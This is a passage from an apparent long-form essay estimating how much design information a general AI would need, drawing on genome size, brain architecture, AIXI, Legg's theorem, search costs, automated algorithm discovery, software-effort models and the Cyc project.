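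These ratios don't measure how much of intelligence is due to learning, because a brain with a different design would learn less from the same experience. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had human teachers raise a chimpanzee, Nim, and teach him sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs, but his longer sequences mostly repeated the content of his shorter ones. His schooling wasn't identical to a child's, but a shortage of signs to copy can hardly explain why he learned so much less language than a child does.

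### A learner and its supervisor

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed that the brain has two parts, a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and the cerebellum and takes up about 96% of the brain's volume. He argues that it learns from scratch, meaning that its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random signals and becomes useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, supplies drives, such as hunger and the wish for company, and reflexes, such as flinching.

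Learning from scratch differs from a blank slate because the genome would still specify the learning rules, the layout of the regions, the main connections between them, and the whole Steering Subsystem, which signals what is worth learning. Cook mentions laboratory mice that run for cover from images of predators that neither they nor their recent ancestors had met. On Byrnes's account, a crude inborn detector in the Steering Subsystem could trigger this reaction. The Learning Subsystem would then learn to predict the reaction from other signs, so that eventually a smell or a sound, or in a person perhaps the word "spider", could also cause fear.

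Byrnes infers that most of the brain's design information specifies the Steering Subsystem. The same short learning rule can operate throughout the cortex. But an animal can't learn from experience which berries would have killed it, or that it should care about its offspring. Each such drive needs its own inherited instructions for a detector and its connections to hormones or muscles.

If he is right, engineers who wanted only the ability to learn might need far less than the brain's full share of the genome. If the Steering Subsystem accounted for 90% of that share, for example, the remaining 10% would be between 0.8 and 7 megabytes. But nobody has measured the split, and engineers couldn't leave out the Steering Subsystem entirely. Its drives include curiosity and an interest in other people's voices, and a child without them would learn very little. A machine also needs goals, whether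 or not they resemble ours.

### Do cell types support the division?

If inherited circuits need many specialised parts and learned ones don't, the Steering Subsystem should have more kinds of neuron for its size. Siletti and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, measured gene activity in the nuclei of more than three million cells from about 100 places in the brain. They sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and found that neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem, were highly diverse. In a mouse brain atlas published the same year, Yao and colleagues found relatively few neuron types in the upper part of the brain, including the cortex, and many more in the lower part.

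The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone used this pattern to support Byrnes in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that the learning part needs only enough cell types to build a general learning machine, while the steering part needs special cells for many separate inborn reactions. He suggested that much of the brain's evolution went into its reward functions, which signal how well the learner is doing. This would help explain how such a small genome can produce such a capable animal. Fruit flies fit the pattern too. Their reproductive behaviour is largely instinctive, and Cook cites a study that found 113 distinct groups among about 2,500 neurons involved in it.

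The atlases fit Byrnes's theory, but they don't measure how much information each part of the brain contains. The number of cell types depends on where researchers draw the line between similar cells, as Cook notes. Siletti and colleagues found that their clusters largely reflect where cells originate in the embryo, so some of the diversity may be left over from how the brainstem forms. The brainstem also controls breathing, swallowing and eye movements, which need specialised neurons but have little to do with drives. And the cortex could contain a lot of inherited information in the connections between its regions without extra cell types.

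The cell counts do allow a rough calculation of a different kind. If we wrote down, for every ordered pair of the 3,313 subclusters, whether the first type connects to the second, the table would take

3,313² ≈ 11 million bits ≈ 1.4 megabytes

Some of the subclusters aren't neurons, so the real table would be shorter. A full design would also have to specify where cells go, how strong their connections are and how they learn. But the table is still far smaller than a list of individual connections.

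### The case for innate knowledge

Many developmental psychologists think that evolution supplied more than learning rules and drives. Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants inherit "core knowledge", a set of systems for understanding objects, agents, numbers and space. In a 1985 experiment, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, then placed a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box should have been, as though they expected the hidden box to still be there.

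But five months is long enough to learn something. By that age, an infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had more than five million seconds of experience. At 10 bits per second, that would be 54 million bits, more than four times Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for an entire language. Infants may well take in less than adults, but their age alone can't show that the knowledge is innate.

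Experiments on newborns and animals are more convincing. Izard and colleagues (2009) found that babies about two days old looked longer at pictures when the number of objects matched the number of sounds they were hearing, at least when the matching and non-matching numbers were very different, such as 4 and 12. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen one object hide another. The chicks looked for a missing object behind a screen large enough to conceal it rather than one that was too small.

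Some inborn abilities are compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis of learning from scratch. Newborns turn to follow face-like patterns, for example, and a simple detector in the brainstem could make them do so until the cortex has learned what faces look like. The chicks' choice between screens is harder to explain with a simple detector. At least one reported ability failed to replicate when a study across 37 laboratories (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that infants prefer a puppet that helps others to one that hinders them.

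In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed giving machines more built-in abilities, including ways to represent objects, causes, places and the difference between an individual and its kind. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go, relied on built-in rules and a built-in method for searching through moves, as well as what it learned.

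*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) argues that children have "start-up software" for understanding physics and other minds. A neural network that had played the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours did much worse than people who had practised for two. This doesn't show that the software is innate, because the people already had years of experience of jumping and falling. Lake and colleagues left open whether it is inherited or learned very early. Four years later EfficientZero, a program without built-in physics, beat the human score on the median Atari game after two hours of play, though not on Frostbite.

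The dispute affects what the design contains more than how large it is. Marcus's toolkit might take up only kilobytes. Even on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's extreme view, that children are born with the concepts behind their words, the innate knowledge would fit in the genome. At Mollica and Piantadosi's 300 bits each, 40,000 concepts would need 1.5 megabytes, or 2% of the constrained DNA. (Fodor's view is hard to believe because carburettors, for example, are too recent for natural selection to have provided the concept.) But if some innate knowledge is essential and no learning process can replace it, engineers have to find that knowledge, however little there is.

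### What other people supply

Adults learn much of what they know from other people. This knowledge isn't in the genome, and one person couldn't work it out in a lifetime. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly through stories of stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers gathered nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha ate, but hadn't learned the local way to prepare it, which probably removes an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate plenty of it and grew weaker until they died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

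Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration. Henrich takes results like this as evidence that humans stand apart mainly because they can acquire culture, which accumulates over generations. Two-year-olds are still developing, so differences in reasoning that appear later could also be partly inherited.

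Even exact counting seems to depend on culture. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. They had jobs and handled money, but when a set had more than three objects, they couldn't reliably make another set with the same number.

So a machine with exactly the inherited design of a human, switched on alone, would not be a general AI in the sense of doing most of the mental work that people do. It would also need what other people have worked out. Its designers don't have to write this down, because people have already recorded much of it, and AI companies train their models on that text. In the small-genome argument's terms, culture is learned information, so it adds nothing to the length of the design. But the design must let the machine learn from what others have written, which Nim's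 case suggests is not trivial.

Text is also an incomplete record of what people know. People who prepare a poisonous plant safely often can't say why each step is necessary, and an observer who writes down the recipe may leave out the step that matters. Jiang points out that skills such as cycling and playing the piano depend on continual adjustment between a particular brain, body and environment. A pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and senses. A machine could learn from books what a bicycle is and how it stays upright, but to ride one, it would have to practise with the body its engineers gave it.

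## Why a short design can still be hard to find

A machine that could learn from books and practice would still need a design for its learning. In theory this design could be very short. The best-known mathematical definition of a general intelligence fits on one line, but no computer can run it.

### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described AIXI, an idealised agent that repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. After each observation, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced something different. It then acts on the policy p (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

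Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

Here V(p, q) is the total future reward that p would collect in world q up to some time horizon, and the sum covers all the programs that still fit.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent gets more reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds weighted in this way, but AIXI doesn't do best in every world. Hutter gives an example with two worlds. In one, choosing 1 as the first action leads to good rewards forever and choosing 0 leads to none. In the other, the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know at the start which world it is in can't be sure of doing well, however intelligent it is.

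*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence", but one of the remaining choices is the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters for Kolmogorov complexity, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that no such limit applies to AIXI. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI may never explore enough to correct its assumptions, and can then score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure based on another machine. A full design would therefore have to include a good choice of machine.

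AIXI is also impossible to run, because of the halting problem. A program can approach a string's Kolmogorov complexity from above. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can approach AIXI's choices even in this weak sense, but a program can approach the choices of an agent that earns almost as much reward.

Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward, and at each step follows the proven program with the highest estimate. If a program within those limits had human intelligence, Hutter expects AIXItl would match it. But each decision takes AIXItl about t · 2^l steps. The lowest estimate above for the brain's share of the genome was 8 megabytes, or 64 million bits. If a human-level program were that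 long, AIXItl would take roughly 10^19,000,000 times as long as the program to make each decision.

### Legg's theorem

Could a design be short, very general and computable? Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that in one sense it could not. He considered programs that read a sequence of ones and zeros and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. According to his theorem, any computable predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n satisfies

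K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof constructs a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. A program runs p to get its prediction of the first digit and writes down the opposite. It then gives p that digit, gets its prediction of the second, writes down the opposite again, and so on. This program is just p with a few extra instructions, so the sequence can be only slightly more complex than p. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n but never learns this one, the sequence must be more complex than n. So p must have a complexity of nearly n or more.

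A useful general intelligence could still have a short design. Legg also describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit, for large enough n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The sequences it can't learn are very slow to produce, since 2^n is already about 10^30 steps for the hundredth digit alone.

However, the small predictor is too slow to be useful to an engineer. To predict the digit after the first n, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that fits the digits so far. After 100 digits, this would take up to 6 × 10^60 steps. Legg's definition of learning leaves out running time and the number of mistakes made while learning, both of which matter a great deal in practice.

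His proof does carry over to measures of complexity that include running time. Any fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as fast to compute. But every term of that sequence is chosen to contradict the predictor's guess, and we have little reason to expect the natural world to behave like that. The theorem therefore sets no minimum length for a machine that learns quickly in a world like ours.

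Legg also showed that beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no proof in a given formal system can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Blind search

Suppose that a short, fast program for general intelligence exists, but nobody can derive it. The simplest experiment is to try programs until one works. Leonid Levin's method, from 1973, avoids getting stuck on programs that never stop. It gives each program a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length:

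1. Choose a time budget, B.
2. Run every program p for at most B · 2^(−ℓ(p)) steps.
3. If no program has solved the problem, double B and repeat.

According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), Levin search solves a problem as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a factor of 2^L, where L is the length of that program. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* explains that theorists can still call the method optimal because the factor, though it may be huge, doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter avoids the factor by also searching for proofs of how fast programs run, but he later admitted that this adds a fixed overhead that is even larger.

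Ray Solomonoff measured the difficulty of a search by what he called the conceptual jump size,

T / P

where T is the time it takes to test the solution and P is the probability that the searcher gives it beforehand. In a blind search every extra bit halves P, so P = 2^(−L), and finding a program of L bits takes on the order of 2^L trials.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed about 10^41 operations. Even if one operation were enough to test a program, that many tests would cover only

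log₂(10^41) ≈ 136 bits

This is 17 bytes, one byte less than the Python program that prints 01 half a million times. Smith's estimate of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, 6 kilobytes, is one of the smallest that anyone has proposed, but finding that much information would take more than 10^14,000 trials. Faster computers hardly help, because doubling the number of trials adds only one bit to the length of the design that can be found.

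A realistic test would also take far more than one operation. Levin search requires a quick way to check a solution, and there is no quick check for general intelligence. Even a human child takes years to show it. If each test took 10^20 operations, the same total number of operations would only be enough to search designs of up to 70 bits.

These figures assume that just one program works. If 2^20 (about a million) programs of the same length worked, the search would be about a million times shorter, as if the program had 20 fewer bits. Nobody knows how common intelligent programs are.

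### Partial credit

Evolution didn't have to find the human brain in a single jump, because it could keep partial successes. Suppose that a design has 1,000 bits, and that a searcher can find it in blocks of k bits, where each correct block improves the score by itself. Each block takes up to 2^k trials, and there are 1000/k blocks, so the whole search takes at most

(1000/k) · 2^k trials

| Bits that must be right before the score improves | Trials for a 1,000-bit design |
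|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 52 million |
| 50 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 10^31 |
| 1,000 | 10^301 |

How hard a design is to find depends mostly on the largest number of bits that must be right together before any improvement shows, and hardly at all on its total length. A design of tens of megabytes could be easy to find if every few bits made a visible difference, while a design of 200 bits could be infeasible to find if it did nothing until it was complete.

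A combination lock that opens only when every digit is right gives no partial credit, so a nearly correct guess is no more informative than any other wrong guess. Worden made the same point about the Krebs cycle. Partial credit can also lead a search to a design that no small change can improve, even though a very different design would be much better.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much partial credit helps in a search for learning programs. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, random search found only about one program in 10^7 that did better than a standard hand-designed one, although the researchers had fixed the programs' lengths and allowed only the necessary operations. An evolutionary search, which kept copying and changing its best programs, was five times as efficient. For harder tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's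 advantage was much larger. When the data came from a simple neural network, only evolution found a solution.

Worms, fish and apes all survive with less than human intelligence, so many intermediate designs on the way to the human brain must have been useful. But this doesn't show how much luck each step took. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only a species that has become intelligent can ask how likely its evolution was, so its members would find a successful path in their own history even if such paths were extremely rare.

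Solomonoff wanted to shorten the search by raising the probability assigned to the solution. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he imagines a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10^(−16). Finding it would take 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine had learned from earlier problems to write the same solution in half as many bits, the probability would be 10^(−8) and the search would take 100 seconds.

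Solomonoff therefore proposed training a machine on a sequence of problems, in which the solution to each could supply parts for the solution to the next. In a small demonstration of this idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's problem solver found a general method for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle after practising on a simpler task. But someone has to design the sequence, and Solomonoff admitted that trainers would sometimes not know how to break a jump into smaller ones and might then have to program the missing function themselves.

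Grace Solomonoff writes in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* that Levin search has seen little use on real problems. She describes a way to add partial credit by giving a program more time whenever it prints another correct digit of the answer. This would help only with problems where a partly correct answer suggests the program is promising.

### Baum's argument that evolution did the work

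In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum uses the small size of the genome to argue against writing a mind by hand. He agrees with Kurzweil that the mind is a program and that DNA holds a compact description of it. But he thinks the program understands the world because it is compact, and that only an enormous amount of computation could have made it compact.

A counting argument supports the link between compactness and understanding. There are 2^L programs of L bits. The chance that any particular one matches m random yes-or-no observations is 2^(−m), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most

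2^L · 2^(−m) = 2^(L−m)

If a 1,000-bit program fits 1,100 observations, the chance that this is a fluke is at most 2^(−100). The program has almost certainly captured a real pattern and will probably work on new cases of the same kind. A program as long as the data could fit it just by storing the answers.

When Real and colleagues evolved programs on a single task, the best program had the right parameters for that task written into it. With 100 tasks that each needed different parameters, evolution produced a program that learned the parameters.

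Finding a compact program that fits a lot of data is usually much harder than checking one. For many kinds of program, every known method has to try exponentially many candidates in the worst case. On Baum's view, evolution did this search over billions of years, and people can't repeat it by thinking. We use the resulting concepts but can't inspect the code behind them. A programmer who tries to write down common sense will therefore probably produce a long list of facts and miss the short program that makes people good at handling new ones.

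Hutter raises the more extreme possibility that evolution put something like the number Ω into our genes. The digits of Ω encode the answers to undecidable problems, and anyone who knew the first n digits could work out which programs of up to n bits ever stop. If our genes contained such information, nobody could derive an efficient intelligence from a simple definition, and engineers would have to copy the information from genes or brains. This seems unlikely to matter much, because the time needed to compute n digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n, so even evolution could have found very few of them.

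Baum's explanation of why the genome is compact is also open to doubt. The genome contains large amounts of repetitive DNA, and the useful part may be short because copying errors limit how much DNA selection can maintain. This objection doesn't affect the counting argument, which depends only on how short the program is.

A more serious problem for Baum is that engineers can search in ways that evolution can't, such as by reasoning. The network that evolution found for Real and colleagues has 14 instructions, including the ones that adjust its parameters. If each instruction took ten bits to specify, the program would be 140 bits long, slightly more than 10^41 blind trials could cover. Partial credit made the search feasible, but a person who knows calculus can derive the same instructions on paper without testing any candidates.

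Engineers can also copy a useful mechanism from a neuroscience paper or from someone else's code, whereas a fish species that would benefit from a feature of the octopus eye has to evolve it independently.

Gradients are the third advantage. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if each of a network's parameters moved slightly from its current value. By a standard estimate, which Finzi and colleagues use in a paper discussed below, a training step takes about three times as much computation as a prediction. So a network with a billion parameters can get this information for all of them with the computation of about three predictions. Testing the parameters one at a time would take about a billion predictions. Gradients work on numbers that can change smoothly, though, and most choices in a program's text can't.

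Baum's argument is therefore strong against the idea that people could write a finished mind unaided, but much weaker against the idea that engineers could write a learning program and leave the rest to a computer. They would still have to find the learning program, but it may be far simpler than the mind it produces.

### How computation makes information usable

AlphaZero shows how much skill computation can produce from a short description. It began with the rules of a game and a learning method, both short, and used no human games. For chess, it played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and could then beat the strongest conventional chess program. Its network had millions of parameters, but as with any trained model, they added almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity beyond the code, the rules and the random numbers used in training.

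A program that plays perfect chess has an even shorter description. It examines every possible continuation and chooses the best, but nobody can run it to the end. AlphaZero's parameters are useful because they give good answers quickly.

Hutter illustrates the same point with an encrypted message. In RSA, the sender encrypts a message with a public number that is the product of two secret primes. The instruction "factor the public number, then decrypt" is short, so the primes add almost no description length. But no known method can factor a large enough public number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. With a typical 2,048-bit key, each prime is only 128 bytes long, and someone who learns one of them can decrypt the message immediately.

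A practical design for a mind may contain many such precomputed answers, which would make it longer than the shortest possible description but far faster to run. The genome could contain some too, and engineers who replaced them with a shorter program might have to redo the computation.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with limited computing time. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

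|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, so it measures the structure that a learner could extract in the time available. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that learner.

For example, a good random-number generator can stretch a 100-bit seed into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is little more than 100 bits. But a learner with limited time can't detect the pattern, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. More computation can therefore create a lot of apparent information without adding anything that such a learner could learn.

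In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules for black and white squares produce shapes that travel and collide. With unlimited time, a learner could use the rules to simulate every step. Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with less time should instead learn the types of shape and how they behave, and that this may require a longer program than the one that produced the data. A chess player learns about pawn structures for roughly the same reason, since she can't examine every continuation.

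Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the way a neural network's error falls during training. Suppose a network is trained on a million words and its error on them averages one bit per word more than its final error. The extra million bits, or 125 kilobytes, are a rough measure of how much it has learned. A more rigorous method usually gives lower figures but generally ranks data similarly.

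The theory is far from explaining the size of today's models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they can guarantee is only logarithmic in the size of the data. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't make the structure useful for any particular task. For example, a long self-play run could teach a network a lot about a game without teaching it anything about cooking.

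### Searching for learning algorithms automatically

If computation can turn a short learning program into a capable player, it might also find the learning program. AutoML-Zero was an early test of this. Each candidate program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the answers. The search could build each part from 65 mathematical operations, mostly of high-school level.

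The population started with empty programs. At each step, the system picked ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. In the main experiment, 10,000 processes ran for five days, each testing between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second. In total they tested about 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 programs, as many as a blind search would need to cover 43 to 45 bits.

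The best program learned to distinguish two kinds of small photograph with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network. Evolution also produced techniques that people had already invented, such as gradually reducing the size of the learning steps. Programs that did this appeared in all 30 runs when there was little time for training, but in only three of 30 when there was more.

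However, people had already made many important choices, including the three-part structure, the loop through the training examples and the score. They also had to analyse the evolved code by hand before some of it would work well on new tasks. The search couldn't represent convolution, a standard way of applying the same parameters across an image. Without loops, it also had to discover every layer of a network separately.

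*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) went further. The researchers looked for a rule that tells a game-playing agent how to adjust its parameters in response to rewards. A second neural network, the meta-network, served as the rule. It received the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent to move towards. They used gradients to train the meta-network so that agents following its targets would earn more reward.

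The resulting rule outperformed the best hand-designed ones on 57 Atari games. It also did better than established methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search. Finding the rule took about 600 million steps of play per Atari game. The meta-network could determine what some of the agent's predictions meant, which researchers normally specify. But these researchers had chosen the networks, the use of gradients and some predictions with a fixed meaning.

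Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs. It also sped up part of the code used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their total training time by 1%.

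| System | Left to the search | Fixed beforehand | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | The instructions for setting up, predicting and learning | The three parts, the operations, the training loop and the score | About 10^13 programs or more |
| Oh and colleagues' rule | What targets the agent should learn from | The networks, the use of gradients, some predictions and the games | About 600 million steps in each of 57 games |
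| AlphaEvolve | Changes to marked parts of a program | The starting program, the language models and the automatic test | Thousands of suggestions |

AlphaEvolve needs so few trials because the changes suggested by a language model trained on human code are much more likely to be sensible than random ones, which makes Solomonoff's P far higher. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Sakana AI released later in 2025, tried only about 150 programs before it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's way of packing 26 circles into a square. These searches start with a great deal of information from people, much of it in the language model, so their short running times don't show how hard the same discoveries would be without it.

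All of these systems also depend on fast, automatic scoring. Real and colleagues could test thousands of programs a second because each one had to sort only simplified versions of tiny images. A new method for training a large AI model might take weeks to test at full size. Researchers can try it on small models first, but a method that performs best on those may lose its advantage as the model grows.

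## How much engineers can specify by hand

All of these searches began with parts people had written, such as a list of operations or an automatic test. People could also try to write the whole design themselves. In 1950, when only a few computers existed, Alan Turing estimated how long that would take.

### Turing's billion digits

Turing (1950) asked how large a program would have to be to pass as a person in a typed conversation. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of the storage held visual memories, and said he would be surprised if the conversation needed more than 10^9 digits. That is 125 megabytes, which happens to match Landauer's later estimate of how much an adult remembers.

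Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing's calculation assumes that everyone works every day of the year. With 250 working days a year, the job needs 80 people. Turing also assumed that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", which is unrealistic in programming.

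Turing proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program for a child's mind and then teach it. His billion digits described an adult's mind, which results from an initial state, an education and other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. This is the small-design argument, made without evidence from the genome three years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

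Turing did not expect the first child machine to work. He imagined an experimenter teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He had tried teaching one such machine himself, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

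He also saw that rewards and punishments alone would be a very slow way to teach. A pupil that receives only these signals can learn at most one bit from each. At one signal per second, learning a billion bits would take 32 years without sleep. The teacher would therefore need another channel, such as a language for giving instructions.

### The size of modern software

Programmers have since written far more than a billion digits. One example is the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that manages the hardware for other programs. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* reports that the files of a test version from June 2026 took up 1.6 gigabytes. Two of the several line counters run on it agreed on about 42.6 million lines, of which 32.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines.

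Much of that is repetition. A compressed copy of a slightly earlier version (Hugging Face's *linux-7.0.tar.xz*) takes up 157 megabytes, about a tenth as much. That is still nearly twice the 83 megabytes of constrained DNA in the human genome.

Some collections of code are larger. In its 2025 announcement of Debian 13, the Debian project counted about 1.46 billion lines of code in the operating system, which includes thousands of separate applications. Google engineers reported that the company's shared code had reached two billion lines by 2015.

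Even the compressed size of Linux overstates how hard it was to design. According to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, more than half of the code consists of drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has 6.35 million lines, many of them in mostly machine-generated files that list the chips' internal control settings. The parts that allocate memory and processor time account for very little of the kernel's growth.

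### The price of a million lines

How much work would Kurzweil's million lines take? In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published a model called COCOMO, based on data from 63 projects. Its basic version estimates the labour from the length of the program:

E = a · S^b

Here E is the effort in person-months and S is the number of lines in thousands. The constants a and b depend on the kind of project.

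| Kind of project | a | b | Effort for a million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic (a small team with a familiar problem) | 2.4 | 1.05 | About 280 person-years |
| Semi-detached (in between) | 3.0 | 1.12 | About 570 person-years |
| Embedded (strict requirements, often tied to hardware) | 3.6 | 1.20 | About 1,190 person-years |

Because b is greater than one, doubling the length of a program more than doubles the work. For the whole Linux kernel, the organic formula gives about 10,900 person-years, which sk's line counter converted to $1.47 billion.

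Kurzweil may have underestimated the number of lines. He allowed 25 bytes per line, but his 25 million bytes were meant to be the size after compression. The Linux files compress to about five bytes per line of code. At that rate, 25 million bytes would correspond to roughly five million lines. COCOMO would estimate the work at 1,500 to 8,200 person-years, which is less than its estimate for Linux.

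None of these figures is precise. Boehm found that the basic model came within a factor of two of the real effort for only 60% of the projects he had used to build it. More importantly, the model assumes that the programmers know what they are trying to make. It covers design, coding and testing, but not the years that researchers might spend discovering what the program ought to do. Large software companies employ thousands of programmers, so one of these companies could have built a general AI decades ago if doing so were a familiar problem that took a few thousand person-years.

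### Cyc

Turing had mentioned a different kind of child machine, with a complete system of logic built in and a memory largely filled with definitions and statements. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building something like it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas.

Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had used rules of thumb to search for new ideas. Both made promising discoveries at first but few later, and he concluded that they contained too little knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) announced the new project in *CYC*. They argued that large programs had two main limitations. The programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and they took too much manpower to write. Lenat hoped to overcome both by giving a computer the common sense that people rely on when their specialised knowledge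 is not enough.

Lenat's staff wrote Cyc's common-sense knowledge as statements in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gave examples in English, such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Hardly anyone writes such things down, because readers already know them. Cyc's builders also sorted statements into contexts, so that Cyc could contain both the statement that vampires do not exist and the statement that, in fiction, Dracula is a vampire.

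Cyc's developers planned to enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to learn from ordinary text and eventually from its own experiments. Lenat expected machine learning to start taking over in the mid-1990s. In 1986 he estimated that the project would need at least 250,000 rules. Some accounts give his labour estimate as 350 person-years and others as at least 1,000.

The project far exceeded all of those figures. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 120 times as many rules as Lenat's minimum, although the later count probably includes many simple statements that he would not have counted in 1986. The average was 15,000 rules per person-year, or about 60 per working day.

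Cyc was also large by Turing's standard. By 2017 its vocabulary had about 1.5 million terms, so choosing one takes 20 or 21 bits. If a typical statement combines five of them, it takes about 100 bits, and 30 million statements take

30 million × 100 bits = 3 × 10^9 bits = 375 megabytes

This is a rough upper bound, since many of the statements could be predicted from others. But it is three times what Turing thought a machine would need to imitate an adult convincingly, and Cyc's builders used about two-thirds of the labour he had estimated.

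Cyc could do useful work. When its makers launched it commercially, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that it could infer that a dropped apple falls. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic used it for problems such as preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. Cyc could also show its reasoning, because each conclusion followed from explicit statements.

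Cyc never became able to take over its own education. Liu finds no evidence that it had general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy made its abilities harder to judge. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos calling Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI".

Critics disagree about why Cyc fell short. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) concluded from Cyc that a machine needs frameworks beyond logic. Reasoning from so many statements was also impractical with a general method of proof, which has far too many possible next steps. Cyc's engineers therefore also had to write more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each fast on a particular kind of question.

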